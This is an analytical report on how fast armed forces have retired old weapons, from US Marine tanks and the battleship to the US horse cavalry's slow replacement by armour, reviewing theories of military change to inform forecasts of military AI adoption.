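# How fast armed forces abandon old weapons, and what that predicts for military AI

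## What it means to abandon a weapon, and how to time it

Armed forces give up their main weapons at very different speeds. The United States Marine Corps published a plan to give up its tanks in March 2020, and the first of them left that summer (Stars and Stripes, *A farewell to armor*). The Corps shut its last active-duty tank battalion in May 2021 (UPI, 2021). The US Navy took far longer to give up the battleship. Aircraft carriers displaced it as the leading warship during the Second World War, but the Navy did not retire its last battleship, the USS Missouri, until March 1992 (Naval History and Heritage Command, *Missouri (BB 63)*).

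Historians, political scientists and budget analysts have all tried to explain why armed forces take a year to abandon one weapon and half a century to abandon another. Armed forces are now buying artificial intelligence (AI), and anyone who plans for war or hopes to regulate it needs some idea of how soon AI will displace today's crews, vehicles and headquarters. Past cases are the obvious guide, but they need careful reading, because "the Navy abandoned the battleship" can refer to several events decades apart.

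### What a platform carries with it

Military writers call a vehicle, ship or aircraft that carries weapons or sensors a platform. The word also covers the crews and units around the machine, which are usually harder to remove than the machine itself.

*America's Military Is Choking on Old Technology* (Blanken and two co-authors, 2018) describes how attachments to a technology build up. Before a large organisation can use a technology widely, it has to recruit and train specialists, write procedures, put up buildings and pay for maintenance. Its members then come to see the technology as part of who they are, so a threat to the machine feels like a threat to them. In an armed force, this attachment is strongest within a branch, a professional group such as the cavalry or naval aviation with its own careers and budget. It also influences doctrine, the official teaching on how the force fights.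 Outside the force, manufacturers want the contracts and members of Congress want the jobs, and firms strengthen congressional support by spreading production over many districts. The evidence is a handful of well-known cases that fit the argument, so the article explains why abandonment can be slow but not how slow it usually is.

The Marine Corps' tank branch was small. An estimated 800 Marines held tank jobs when the plan to give up tanks came out, and the Corps offered them other work or, for those with at least 15 years' service, early retirement, according to Defense News' *New in 2021* (2020). In one reserve company, 39 of about 80 members moved to the Idaho Army National Guard, most of them to keep working with tanks.

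*Force Design 2030* (Gonzales, 2021) reports that by November 2021 the Marine Corps had also transferred more than 400 of its more than 450 tanks to the Army, and was handing over the recovery vehicles that tow broken tanks and the armoured vehicles that lay bridges for them. This is officially called divestment, the deliberate removal of a platform and its units, usually to free money and people. A service can divest by transferring equipment to another service, selling it to a foreign partner, putting it in long-term storage or trading it in at auction for credit. Divestment seldom means only scrapping, so any date for abandonment should specify who gave the weapon up. The United States still had tanks after the Marine Corps gave them up. Germany retired its Gepard anti-aircraft gun long ago, but Ukrainian crews now use it to shoot down Russian drones.

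The Gepard example comes from the Modern War Institute's *From Relic to Relevance*, in which the Czech staff officer Lukáš Dyčka sorted the ways a weapon can become obsolete into five:

- It belongs to a past era of warfare, like the spear.
- Its purpose no longer fits current doctrine, as when armies fighting insurgents left their tanks in storage.
- A successor does the job better.
- Spare parts or ammunition have run out.
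- The metal or the explosive has physically decayed.

Only the last is always final. Armies have reversed the second and the fourth many times, which is one reason to define a legacy platform by opinion, as one still in service that its owner, or a strong body of opinion, thinks outdated for the wars expected. That opinion can be wrong. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, counters the usual stories of stubborn generals with a list of forces that trusted new technology too early. American and British air leaders in the 1930s expected heavy bombers to win wars nearly alone, and their governments neglected ground forces as a result. A long delay in abandoning a weapon is therefore not in itself evidence of a mistake.

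### Adopting and abandoning are separate events

Most writing about military technology concerns the arrival of new weapons. The historian David Edgerton has argued for a history of technology in use, which differs greatly from a history of inventions, as Shapin explained in *How uses, not innovations, drive human technology*. The German army of the Second World War made the tank famous, but horses pulled two-thirds of its vehicles, and more than a million horses were still at work near the end of the war, according to the military history writer John Perry. Dating the end of the horse from the arrival of the German tank divisions would therefore put it too early by at least the length of the war.

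Sometimes the two events coincide. In the mid-1980s the US Army replaced its M60 tanks in Germany with the new M1 Abrams, and each battalion that turned in its old tanks quickly received new ones. The Heritage Foundation's *Want To Shed Older Weapons?* presents this as the right way to replace a weapon. Russia adopted a new magazine rifle in 1891 and within five years had made two million, enough for every soldier. In both cases the new weapon went to the people who had used the old one, so nobody's career or regiment depended on keeping the older model. The horse and the battleship were different because their successors belonged to other professions.

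The distinction affects which statistics are useful. The Russian figure comes from *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025), which introduced a data set on when each country adopted a range of land and air weapons between 1816 and 2023. Hariri and Wingender code an old weapon as "superseded" from the year a country starts to use a better one in the same category. They justify this rule by observing that armies like standard equipment and replace it fast once they begin, which holds well for rifles. For weapons that have their own branch of the armed forces, the dates are good evidence of when a country adopted a new weapon but weak evidence of when it abandoned the old one. France, for example, adopted an effective breech-loading (rear-loading) field gun in 1877 and a much improved gun in 1898, so the older type is coded as superseded from 1898, but French gunners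 still fired guns of the older family in the First World War.

### Four dates

Four dates help to keep these events apart.

- First use is the date on which a force first uses the new weapon in service or battle.
- Decision is the date on which those in charge formally order the replacement or removal of the old platform.
- Changeover is the date on which the force organises itself around the new weapon and gives the old one a supporting role.
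- Last retirement is the date on which the last front-line unit with the old platform goes.

They need not come in that order, and a force can take the decision more than once. The Navy retired the Missouri in February 1955 and kept it in reserve for three decades at Bremerton, Washington, where it became a tourist attraction. It went back into service in May 1986, fought in the Gulf War of 1991, and retired again the next year. How long the Navy took to give up this ship depends on the dates one picks:

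- From the first US aircraft carrier (1922) to the Missouri's final retirement (1992): 70 years.
- From the end of the war in which carriers took over (1945) to its first retirement (1955): 10 years.

Both figures are correct. A forecaster who took the first as typical would expect seven times the delay of one who took the second.

The comparison between the Marines and the Navy has the same problem. The Marine figure of about 14 months runs from decision to last retirement. The battleship figure of about half a century runs from changeover to last retirement, so it includes all the years in which the Navy laid ships up, kept them and brought them back. The Marine tanks have no sensible first-use date because no single new weapon replaced them. The Corps planned to rely on the Army for heavy armour and to spend its own money on rocket artillery, drones and light reconnaissance units. The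 Navy was still slower by any reasonable measure, but a good part of the gap comes from measuring the two cases from different starting points.

### Who decides in the United States

Much of the detailed evidence is American, partly because the American process for retiring weapons leaves written records. In outline, a military service asks to retire a weapon, the Secretary of Defense approves the request, and Congress provides the funding and can forbid the retirement.

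Requests to retire a weapon are part of an annual budget cycle that usually begins more than two years before the year the services spend the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Senior officials first issue planning guidance, which typically covers what to invest in and what to divest. Each service then proposes a five-year funding plan. The Pentagon's cost-assessment office reviews the plans, and the Secretary of Defense can order changes at this stage or when the services turn the plan's first year into a detailed budget. The President normally sends the result to Congress in February.

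The Constitution lets Congress raise armies, maintain a navy and make rules for both, but limits army appropriations to two years. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains that the Supreme Court has suggested Congress might exceed its power if it interfered with the conduct of military operations, though that limit has proved hard to define. Congress clearly has the power to set how many aircraft the Air Force must keep.

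Congress controls retirements through two annual bills. The authorisation act sets policy and can prohibit a retirement, and the appropriations act provides the money. In its 2026 request, the Air Force asked to retire all 162 of its remaining A-10s, a ground-attack aircraft that its leaders consider too vulnerable for a war against a strong opponent. Lawmakers used the authorisation bill to make it keep at least 103 until the end of September 2026, which allowed only 59 to go, and they refused to let it retire any of the 21 F-15E fighters it had proposed to cut, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Defense Bill, Congress Rejects Bid to Retire A-10s, F-15Es*. The Air Force had requested no money to operate the A-10s. Keeping 103 would cost roughly $270 million, which the bill's funding tables did not add, so either the appropriators or the Air Force would have to find the money.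 President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*.

The usual legal way to stop a retirement is to ban spending on it, since a service can't close a squadron without spending money. For example, an amendment for 2027 proposed by Representative Hamadeh of Arizona would forbid the Pentagon to use any of its funds to retire, divest or store A-10s if that would take their number below a set level.

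Members of Congress also complain that the armed forces change too slowly. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the lagging purchase of new technology and the "slow and incomplete application" of battlefield lessons to training and doctrine. A legislator can want new weapons and still want the old squadron to stay in the district until they arrive. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, major US weapon programmes are now expected to take more than 12 years to deliver a first usable capability. Where lawmakers insist on having the replacement first, the time to last retirement cannot be shorter than that.

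### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases. Forecasters start with it, then consider what is special about the present case. The reference class is the set of past cases they take it from.

A forecaster might ask how long an air force will keep crewed fighters once uncrewed aircraft can do most of their work. The base rate is several decades if the reference class is cavalry and battleships, closer to five years if it is rifles, and little more than one year after the order if it is Marine tanks. None of these classes is automatically the right one, so the forecaster has to argue that the chosen cases resemble the fighter case in the ways that determine speed, such as whether the new weapon goes to the same crews, whether there is a war on, and who can veto the change.

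The sample is also biased toward famous cases. Cavalry and battleships are in the textbooks because they lasted so long after their critics had written them off, while weapons that disappeared quietly and on schedule attract few historians. A base rate drawn only from famous cases will probably make abandonment look slower than it is.

### What "military AI" covers

The phrase "military AI" covers at least three kinds of thing, and they differ in what they might replace.

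Decision-support systems are software that sorts information for human commanders or proposes actions to them. Examples include programs that pick out vehicles in drone video and suggest which to strike, and programs that recommend how to route supplies. Office tools are the kind of products that civilian organisations also use, such as chatbots that draft, summarise and translate. Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human control once launched. A drone that a pilot steers by radio all the way to its target is not autonomous.

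The difference between the first kind and the third depends as much on procedure as on engineering. The same target-recognition software supports a decision if an officer approves each strike, but is part of an autonomous weapon if the officer has no further role after launch.

The four dates fit autonomous weapons best, because such weapons could take over the work of crewed tanks, ships and aircraft, each of which has its own branch and factories. With decision-support software, one can date the first use and perhaps the changeover, when a headquarters reorganises its staff around the software, but the software replaces desks and habits instead of a weapon. Office tools may never have a last retirement, because forces can adopt them without closing a squadron. In the same 2026 act that stopped the A-10 retirements, Congress set up a pilot programme to expand the use of generative AI, software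 that produces text and images, in training and in testing proficiency, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *The FY26 NDAA*.

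## Theories of why armed forces resist or accept change

Theories of military change mostly explain why armed forces adopt weapons, but they also help explain how fast forces abandon them. Each theory centers on a different obstacle to change, and some obstacles last much longer than others. A shortage of money can end with the next budget, while an officer's attachment to a weapon may last a whole career.

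Most of these theories start from the fact that an armed force is a bureaucracy. The political scientist Stephen Rosen wrote that military organisations have difficulty changing because "they are designed not to change". The Strategy Bridge's *The New Testament of Strategic Innovation* explains that a bureaucracy's purpose is to perform established tasks uniformly and regularly. Soldiers depend on that regularity under fire, so a theory of military change has to explain what overcomes resistance that is usually useful.

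### Attachment and the missing test

In 1958 the American historian Edward Katzenbach published an article on why horse cavalry had lasted so far into the twentieth century. One of his two main explanations was that cavalry officers were attached to the horse and defended it because their standing depended on it. He called this "the emotion-packed matter of prestige". *Reactionaries or Realists?* (Searle, 2023), a study of the British cavalry between the world wars, quotes the phrase.

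Armed forces also resist change because nothing in peacetime settles whether a new weapon is better than an old one. Blanken and two co-authors note that markets drive out old technologies when new ones appear, since a company that clings to an outdated product loses customers. An army at peace has no customers to lose. A writer in Military Strategy Magazine similarly argues that planners can only guess how new ideas will perform, because the battlefield is the only test that counts. Even a past war may not settle the argument, since each side can cite the campaigns that support its view. After 1918, British defenders of horse cavalry pointed to the mounted campaign in Palestine.

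Under this theory, a force keeps its old weapon in peacetime until the people attached to it retire, which can take decades, but gives it up quickly once a battle goes badly enough.

Katzenbach's evidence came only from the cavalry, and historians dispute even that case. As Searle reports, David French blamed a lack of funding for the slow mechanisation of the British cavalry, and Gervase Phillips argued that keeping cavalry units was not a sign of hostility to technology. Searle agrees that the officers did not resist machines as such, but finds that they bitterly opposed the social consequences of abolishing the cavalry. If French is right, more money would have shortened the delay, whereas if Searle is right, a government could shorten it by letting the regiment survive with different equipment.

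### Civilian leaders or senior officers

Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) argues that the push for change comes from outside the armed forces. Griffin (2017) notes in *Military Innovation Studies*, a review of the field, that scholars often call Posen the father of the field. Posen compared British, French and German doctrine between the world wars. In his account, a service left alone refines what it already does. When a foreign threat grows, political leaders begin to fear defeat, look closely at military plans and intervene. Because they lack technical knowledge, they rely on "mavericks", officers with unconventional ideas who are willing to work with civilians.

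Posen's main example of successful change is Fighter Command, the part of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) that won the Battle of Britain in 1940. The RAF's leaders preferred bombers, but in 1937 a civilian minister, Sir Thomas Inskip, shifted the priority to fighters. The early history of long-range missiles fits the same pattern. The US Air Force, run by bomber officers, gave missiles little priority until a civilian appointee, Trevor Gardner, pushed them forward in 1953 and 1954. On Posen's account, change is slow when leaders see little threat, but it can take only a few years once they are frightened.

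Rosen (1994), in *Winning the Next War*, a book first published in 1991, put the push inside the service. Peacetime change, in this account, goes through four steps:

1. Respected senior officers notice a lasting change in the world, such as a new rival or the arrival of aircraft.
2. They work out what Rosen calls a new theory of victory, an idea of how the next war will be won.
3. They turn it into specific tasks that units can practise.
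4. They create a promotion path, so that officers who specialise in those tasks can reach high rank.

The last step limits the speed of change because an officer usually needs more than twenty years to become a general or admiral. A new specialism therefore takes about a generation to produce the people who run the service.

The cases in *Winning the Next War* include naval aviation, the US Marine Corps' preparation for landings on defended beaches, and the US Army's adoption of helicopters to move troops. Generals James Gavin and Hamilton Howze developed the Army's helicopter methods through map exercises and war games. In one of the book's failed cases, President Kennedy pressed the Army to prepare for counterinsurgency (war against guerrillas). The Army formally complied, but advising foreign troops did not help an officer's career, and the change did not last. Rosen concluded that civilians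 can speed up a change already under way but can rarely start one, because they do not control promotions.

Rosen also reinterpreted Posen's best case, arguing that by 1937 the RAF had worked out how to warn, command and direct fighters, so it could absorb radar easily once the equipment worked. Both accept that the minister intervened, but they disagree about when the change began. Dating it from the minister's order makes it seem to have taken only three years.

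Outsiders can also observe promotion while a change is under way. According to Blanken and co-authors, in 2018 the US Air Force and Navy were struggling to recruit and keep drone operators and advance their careers, partly because both services preferred crewed aircraft. On Rosen's theory, this is a sign of slow change, however many drones the services buy.

Rosen argues that change remains difficult in wartime because a force must first learn what to measure. The British army used tanks from 1916 but recognised their value only when it began to judge operations by how many of its own men were lost. American submarine crews in the Pacific changed their tactics quickly, largely because the Navy replaced cautious captains with younger ones, but the Navy was much slower to understand how sinking merchant ships was affecting Japan's economy. Forces learn many such lessons too late to decide the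 war they are fighting.

### Rivalry, culture and change from the field

Griffin recounts that Adam Grissom surveyed this literature in 2006 and sorted it into four schools. Posen's work belongs to the school of civil-military relations, and Rosen's to the school that stresses competition between branches of the same service. The other two schools focus on culture and on rivalry between services.

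Rivalry between services can produce very fast change. Andrew Bacevich's study of the US Army between the Korean and Vietnam wars describes a service losing money and prestige to the Air Force and its nuclear bombers. The Army responded in the later 1950s by reorganising its divisions for a nuclear battlefield, then dropped the design in the early 1960s. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* reports the argument that competition meets fewer institutional barriers between services than within one. That is plausible, since a service chief can overrule a branch but no service can overrule another. Rivalry can also prolong an old weapon's life, because a service that fears losing a mission has a reason to keep a weapon it doesn't much like. The Air Force developed the A-10 partly to stop the Army's armed helicopters from taking over attacks in support of ground troops,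 and it has now spent years trying to retire the aircraft.

Cultural theories focus on which choices officers can imagine. Elizabeth Kier studied the French army after politicians cut conscript service to one year in 1928. The army adopted a defensive doctrine because its officers believed that such briefly trained men could only fight defensively. Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff later named three ways such beliefs change: senior leaders reshape them, an external shock overturns them, or the force copies a foreign military it admires. Leaders may need many years to change beliefs, while a shock can do it in months. Copying can be quick, but it may not be useful. Farrell found, for example, that the Irish army modelled itself on conventional forces abroad, although its founders had fought as guerrillas.

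Culture is also the hardest of these explanations to test, because a historian who knows the outcome can nearly always find a belief that fits it. The theory therefore helps a forecaster only if someone describes the beliefs before the outcome is known.

Grissom's main criticism was that all four schools look at change from the top down and neglect soldiers in the field, who also change how a force fights. For example, engineers designed the German 88-millimetre gun to shoot down aircraft, but German crews in the Spanish Civil War used it against tanks. An official review in 1937 still rejected it for anti-tank use, but it became one of the most feared anti-tank guns of the Second World War.

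Researchers have since filled much of the gap, helped by the access that Western forces gave them during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Their findings, as Griffin summarises them, are less encouraging than Grissom's examples. Sergio Catignani, who studied the British army in Afghanistan, found that good improvisation by small units can reduce the pressure on the institution to learn. Nina Kollars studied gun trucks, the lorries that American soldiers armed and armoured themselves to protect convoys, and found that informal networks solved the problem without necessarily leaving anything permanent behind. So change that starts in the field can bring a new weapon into use years earlier but do little to speed up the decision to remove the old one.

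### Money and reorganisation

Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) looks at how innovations spread among many armed forces, rather than at change within one. According to a review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory holds that an innovation's spread depends on how much money adopting it takes and how much the adopter must reorganise. Each can be high or low, which gives four combinations. Horowitz's cases illustrate three of them, and this report adds the rifle to illustrate the fourth.

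| | Little reorganisation | Much reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Little money** | Spreads fast and widely (a better rifle) | New organisations adopt it before old ones (suicide bombing) |
| **Much money** | Rich states can adopt it (nuclear weapons) | Very few adopt it, and others counter it or find a strong ally (aircraft carriers) |

Suicide bombing shows the mechanism most clearly because it takes little money but requires a group to recruit, train and organise in a new way, and to lose experienced members. Long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and ETA in the Basque Country had methods that had worked for them and did not adopt it, whereas Al-Qaeda, which had little operational history, did.

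The theory also implies that past success can leave a force with old weapons that slow its response to new ones. When Britain's HMS Dreadnought made earlier battleships outdated in 1906, Germany gained ground on Britain partly because it had no large old fleet to rebuild or abandon.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli challenged the statistical part of the theory. Gilli and Gilli, in *The spread of military innovations* (2014), reanalysed Horowitz's data on 233 terrorist groups, of which 41 had adopted suicide bombing. They made three objections, which Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, restate:

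- Horowitz used a group's age to stand for its rigidity, although the management research behind the theory gives at least as much weight to size.
- Horowitz counted age from a group's founding to 2006, even if the group had dissolved long before. A group that existed only in 1983 counts as 23 years old, and one that existed only in 2005 as one year old.
- The analysis assumed that every group wanted to use suicide bombing, so it treated every group that did not as unable to.

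The dating problem matters because 18 of the 41 adopters formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. These groups may have used suicide bombing because the attacks had made it prominent, rather than because they were flexible. Gilli and Gilli proposed that groups adopt the tactic when they face heavily armed opponents, which they measured by the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army. Once they included this measure, the effect of a group's age was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine versions of the analysis.

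Horowitz replied that founding dates are the right measure because the theory concerns whether a group formed before or after the tactic first appeared in 1981. Horowitz also argued that the four size categories were too crude. The counts of armoured vehicles were of little use, in Horowitz's view, because suicide bombers mostly strike fixed targets such as police stations, and because the data stopped in 2001, before the years when suicide attacks were most common. Horowitz held that new tests, which left out groups defunct before 1987, still supported the theory. Gilli and Gilli answered that no version of the founding date can distinguish a flexible group from one that simply formed when the tactic was well known.

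Gilli and Gilli have the stronger argument on the statistics, but the theory still holds for carriers and nuclear weapons, and their own research found that organisational difficulties hold back the spread of drone warfare. Their third objection also applies well beyond terrorism, because a force that has not changed may be able to change but see no reason to.

### When holding on is the right choice

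One reason to keep an old weapon is that its replacement may never arrive. *Transforming Military Power since the Cold War* (Farrell, Rynning and Terriff, 2013) describes two programmes for new families of armoured vehicles, the US Army's Future Combat Systems and the British Army's FRES, that cost large sums and delivered little. The Pentagon cancelled the American vehicles in 2009. If the US Army had already retired its tanks in expectation of them, it would have had neither the tanks nor the new vehicles.

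Waiting can also be a deliberate policy. For technology whose value is still uncertain, Rosen recommended building several prototypes and putting off large purchases until more is known, as the United States did with early guided missiles. From outside, a force following this advice looks much like one resisting change. A force may also have other wars to fight, and it cannot easily prepare for an opponent it may meet in fifteen years by giving up vehicles its troops are using now.

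But defenders of an outdated weapon can use the same reasoning. In 1920 Major-General W. D. Bird argued in the British *Cavalry Journal* that the horse would become obsolete one day, but had not yet. Nobody could refute that in 1920, and an officer could repeat it every year. One way to tell caution from attachment is to ask what evidence would change the defender's mind, and whether anyone is running trials that could produce it.

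Armed forces can also abandon old weapons too quickly. Kuo (2021), in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, describes "self-defeating innovation", in which a service with growing commitments and shrinking resources bets on a new capability to do more with less, and cuts traditional units to fund it. In war, the new capability cannot do the job alone, and troops have to relearn older methods while fighting. Kuo's cases include British armoured forces, which entered the Second World War relying too heavily on tanks without enough infantry and artillery support. Fast divestment under budget pressure therefore does not necessarily mean that the old weapon was obsolete.

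### Peace, war and threatened branches

The expectations below are inferences from each theory's mechanism, not forecasts that the theorists made themselves.

| Theory | In peace | In war | If the new weapon threatens a branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment (Katzenbach) | Decades, as no test settles the argument | Fast after a clear defeat | Slowest, because prestige is at stake |
| Civilian intervention (Posen) | Slow until a threat appears, then a few years | Fast | Slow unless civilians overrule the branch |
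| Promotion paths (Rosen) | About a generation | Often too late to matter | Slow until the new specialists reach high rank |
| Rivalry between services | Fast if another service might take the mission | Weaker effect, as budgets grow | Fast if the weapon belongs to a rival service |
| Culture (Kier, Farrell) | Slow, unless the force copies another | Fast after a shock | Slow if the branch identifies with the machine |
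| Adoption capacity (Horowitz) | Depends on cost and reorganisation | Money is easier, reorganisation is not | Slow, because reorganisation is at its greatest |

The theories agree most closely about branches threatened by change. Nearly all of them imply a long delay unless someone outside the branch forces the change. They also allow that pressure can speed up change in peacetime. Andrew Krepinevich, in The National Interest's *Cavalry to Computer*, estimated that navies took roughly half a century to move from wooden sailing ships to steel battleships like the Dreadnought, while nuclear weapons, their missiles and the organisations around them took about fifteen years to emerge. Both figures measure the adoption of new weapons. Krepinevich attributed such differences partly to how intensely the major powers were competing.

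The theories disagree most about the effect of war, and Ukraine is the best recent test. In Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026), the Ukrainian colonel Mykyta Zhuiko argues that change during the war has been faster than Rosen's timescale. In 2022, units began using commercial drones as a stopgap against a larger enemy. By 2024 and 2025, Ukrainian forces were using thousands of drones a day, and in February 2024, about two years after the full-scale invasion, Ukraine created the Unmanned Systems Forces as a separate branch. Zhuiko concludes that Rosen described how fast armed forces could change before digital technology.

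Ukraine's separate drone branch is strong evidence against Rosen's view of how fast armed forces change, but weaker evidence against his account of how they change. The branch gives drone specialists their own careers, which Rosen thought lasting change required, and Robert Brovdi, who had built up one of the best-known drone units, took command of it in 2025. President Zelensky ordered its creation while the country was fighting for survival, as Posen would have expected. Zhuiko also dates the start of the war to 2014, which would mean the change took closer to a decade than two years. Ukraine has kept its tank and artillery units, so the case gives no date for the end of an old branch.

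## Case history: from horse cavalry to armour, 1916–1950

The US horse cavalry is a complete case of a new weapon displacing an old branch, from the first tanks to the branch's closure. Its officers left letters, testimony and exercise reports at almost every stage. Ukraine's drone branch, by contrast, is too new to have displaced an older one.

In *"Greasy Automatons" and "The Horsey Set"*, a study of the American cavalry between the world wars, Tedesco (1995) describes two kinds of cavalry work. Cavalry charged in the main battle, and before, after and around it they scouted, guarded the army's flanks, raided and chased a beaten enemy. From the middle of the nineteenth century, accurate rifles inflicted heavy losses on charging cavalry, and after the Civil War American troopers usually rode to a fight, dismounted and shot. The role the American cavalry still had to protect was therefore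 mostly scouting and fast movement, which the earliest tanks could not do.

### The infantry gets the tanks, 1916–1927

The British army first sent tanks into battle on the Somme in September 1916. The US Army formed its own Tank Corps, and three American tank battalions fought in late 1918.

American cavalry learned little from the First World War. The Army lacked the ships to carry many horses to France, so four cavalry regiments had no mounts and ran depots that supplied horses to others. One squadron of the 2nd Cavalry rode patrols from September 1918 until mid-October, when poor horses and a lack of replacements ended its service. A board of officers reviewed the war in 1919 and saw no need to change how American cavalry fought. Army leaders regarded trench warfare as an aberration, and their own cavalry's experience gave them no reason to think otherwise.

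In the National Defense Act, which became law on 4 June 1920, Congress abolished the Tank Corps and gave every tank to the infantry, so the cavalry could not legally have any. General Pershing, who had commanded American forces in France, had testified that tanks should support foot soldiers.

The same act gave each combat branch a chief with the rank of major general. These chiefs did not command units but were responsible for their branch's equipment, personnel and training (Seals, 2009, *In Defense of the Horse*). The chief of cavalry was therefore both the officer best placed to propose fewer horsemen and the one responsible for them.

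Money was short as well. The Regular Army shrank to about 130,000 soldiers by 1925 and stayed near that size for a decade. The cavalry lost three of its 17 regular regiments and half the troops (company-sized units) in the others. Tanks at the time were slow, used a lot of fuel and often broke down, and senior War Department officials reasonably saw them as moving machine-gun posts with no place in the cavalry.

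### Two regiments in seven years, 1928–1938

In 1927 Dwight Davis, the civilian US Secretary of War, watched a British experimental force of tanks, armoured cars and motorised guns on exercise and ordered an American copy. It assembled at Camp Meade, Maryland, in July 1928 with tanks from the First World War. By the end of September so many vehicles had broken down that the War Department ended the trial, according to Alexander Bielakowski's chapter in *Cavalry Warfare From Ancient Times to Today*, edited by Black (2024).

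A permanent Mechanized Force followed in October 1930, under a cavalry officer, Colonel Daniel Van Voorhis. It lasted about seven months. In May 1931 the new Chief of Staff, General Douglas MacArthur, decided the Army could not afford a separate mechanised arm. He disbanded the force, moved much of it to the cavalry and told the branches to mechanise themselves. He expected most cavalry regiments to switch to tanks, armoured cars and trucks, keeping horses only for very difficult country.

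The law of 1920 was still in force, so the cavalry called the tanks it bought "combat cars". Many were identical to the infantry's. The new name let the cavalry get its machines but left two branches developing tanks for different purposes. The infantry asked for heavier tanks to break through prepared defences, while the cavalry wanted light, fast ones for pursuit (Nowowiejski, 1994, *Adaptation to Change*).

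Finding soldiers for the machines was harder. Supporters of the horse wanted to revive an inactive regiment and fill it with recruits, so that no mounted regiment would have to convert. They lost, and in 1933 the 1st Cavalry moved from Marfa, Texas, to Fort Knox, Kentucky, to become the first mechanised regiment. Its farewell ceremonies resembled a funeral. Major Robert Grow, who was there, reported that most of the enlisted men welcomed the change, while most of the officers were doubtful and more interested in their next posting with horses. Officers whose promotions depended on horse units had good reason to be doubtful.

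In 1936 Van Voorhis, now a brigadier general commanding the brigade at Fort Knox, asked for a second regiment, the 4th Cavalry, which was stationed in a remote part of South Dakota and had little to do with national defence. The local congressman objected and won over enough colleagues to block the move. Van Voorhis and the Chief of Cavalry then suggested reviving an inactive regiment with unemployed former soldiers, but Congress refused to fund this. The 13th Cavalry joined the brigade in 1938. By then, seven years after MacArthur's order, two of the Regular Army's fifteen active cavalry regiments had given up their horses.

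Field exercises did little to settle the matter, because officers interpreted the results as they pleased. After the 1934 exercises at Fort Riley, Kansas, the branch's own *Cavalry Journal* dwelt on the machines' limits and barely criticised the horse. In 1936 the mechanised brigade delayed an entire infantry corps and overran several of its battalions. At Plattsburg, New York, in August 1939, the brigade's opponents used as much as half of their artillery against it, and the exercise would have ended early if the brigade had not been ordered to halt.

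The journal's most persistent defender of the horse was Brigadier General Hamilton Hawkins, who retired in 1936 and kept writing. In 1937 he argued that light tanks could never carry more than half an inch of armour. A year later he conceded that some tanks had a full inch, but argued that the extra weight would make them too slow to matter. In May 1940, with German tanks deep inside France, he blamed the British and French failures mainly on their decision to give up horses.

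### Herr and the Armored Force, 1938–1940

Major General John Herr became the last Chief of Cavalry in March 1938. Popular accounts present him as an obstacle to the tank. Seals defends him, arguing that he wanted machines as long as they belonged to the cavalry and served alongside mounted units.

The documents support much of that defence. Herr told a congressional subcommittee in 1939 that "the iron horse is here to stay". On 3 October 1939, a month after Germany invaded Poland, he wrote to the new Chief of Staff, General George Marshall, urging him to expand the Fort Knox brigade into a division at once. He suggested that the Army might eventually need four, and noted that Germany had at least ten armoured divisions while the United States had one mechanised brigade.

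But Herr would not convert a single mounted regiment, and he insisted that the men for any new unit come from the reserves, the National Guard or fresh recruits. On 9 October, six days after his letter to Marshall, he rejected a proposal from the brigade's commander, Adna Chaffee, to form the division with officers and men from existing regiments. According to Grow, he said that the War Department would take a horse soldier from him only over his dead body. In such a small army, his condition was close to a refusal. Marshall had turned down the mechanised division earlier in 1939, and Bielakowski lists Herr's stubbornness among the reasons. Nowowiejski notes that Herr also wanted a mechanised unit at the Cavalry School at Fort Riley but would not give up horse units elsewhere to get one, so student officers had none to train with.

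Herr was willing to adopt armour but not to give up horse cavalry, and for two years he could insist on keeping both because of how the Army was organised.

The German attack on France and the Low Countries began on 10 May 1940. That month the US Army was holding large exercises in Louisiana, where it combined the cavalry's mechanised brigade with the infantry's tanks to make its first division-sized tank formation. On 24 May Chaffee met the commander of the infantry's tanks and three other officers in the basement of a high school in Alexandria, Louisiana. They agreed that tanks would have to leave both branches. The chiefs of cavalry and infantry were at the exercises, but nobody invited them.

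When asked for their views afterwards, the two chiefs made nearly the same argument, that German tank divisions were doing the work of cavalry and so no separate organisation was needed. Marshall announced the Armored Force on 24 June, one month after the meeting in the basement and two days after France signed an armistice. It was formed in July under Chaffee. Because the 1920 act still ruled out a separate tank branch, the Army officially set up the new force as a trial.

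The fall of France gave Marshall a reason to go around Herr, who remained unconvinced. Bielakowski divides the American debate into three periods. Until 1928 most cavalry officers thought full mechanisation technically impossible, from then until 1938 they thought it unaffordable, and after that, as American industry revived, most thought it could be done. The German victories and the large increase in funding that ended the budget shortage came so close together that nobody can say for certain how fast the cavalry would have mechanised with only one of them.

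### The last horsemen, 1941–1950

After losing its best machines, the cavalry tried to combine what remained. Nine regiments became "horse-mechanised", each with one squadron that travelled with its horses in trucks and another that used vehicles instead of horses. Each regiment was meant to scout for an army corps.

The US Army tested its horses and tanks in Louisiana in September 1941, in the largest exercises it had ever held. About 470,000 troops and 32,000 horses took part, according to Hayes (2025) in *From Horses to Tanks*. In the first phase, tanks slid off the roads and stuck in the mud while the horses kept going.

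The Carolina exercises that November produced a better comparison. Two horse-mechanised regiments, one from the Regular Army and one from the Ohio National Guard, exchanged squadrons, so that one had only vehicles, the other had only horses, and each was half regular and half National Guard. The regiment with vehicles performed far better. In 1940 Herr had blamed the poor showing of horse cavalry at Plattsburg on badly trained Guardsmen, but that could not explain this result, because both regiments had the same mix of troops. Two regiments in one exercise are a small sample, and Herr complained that the rules had held the horsemen back, but this was the closest the long American debate came to a fair trial. Lieutenant General Lesley McNair, who directed the exercises, praised the horsemen's "magnificent" physical feats in Louisiana but judged that none equalled what the mechanised units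 had done.

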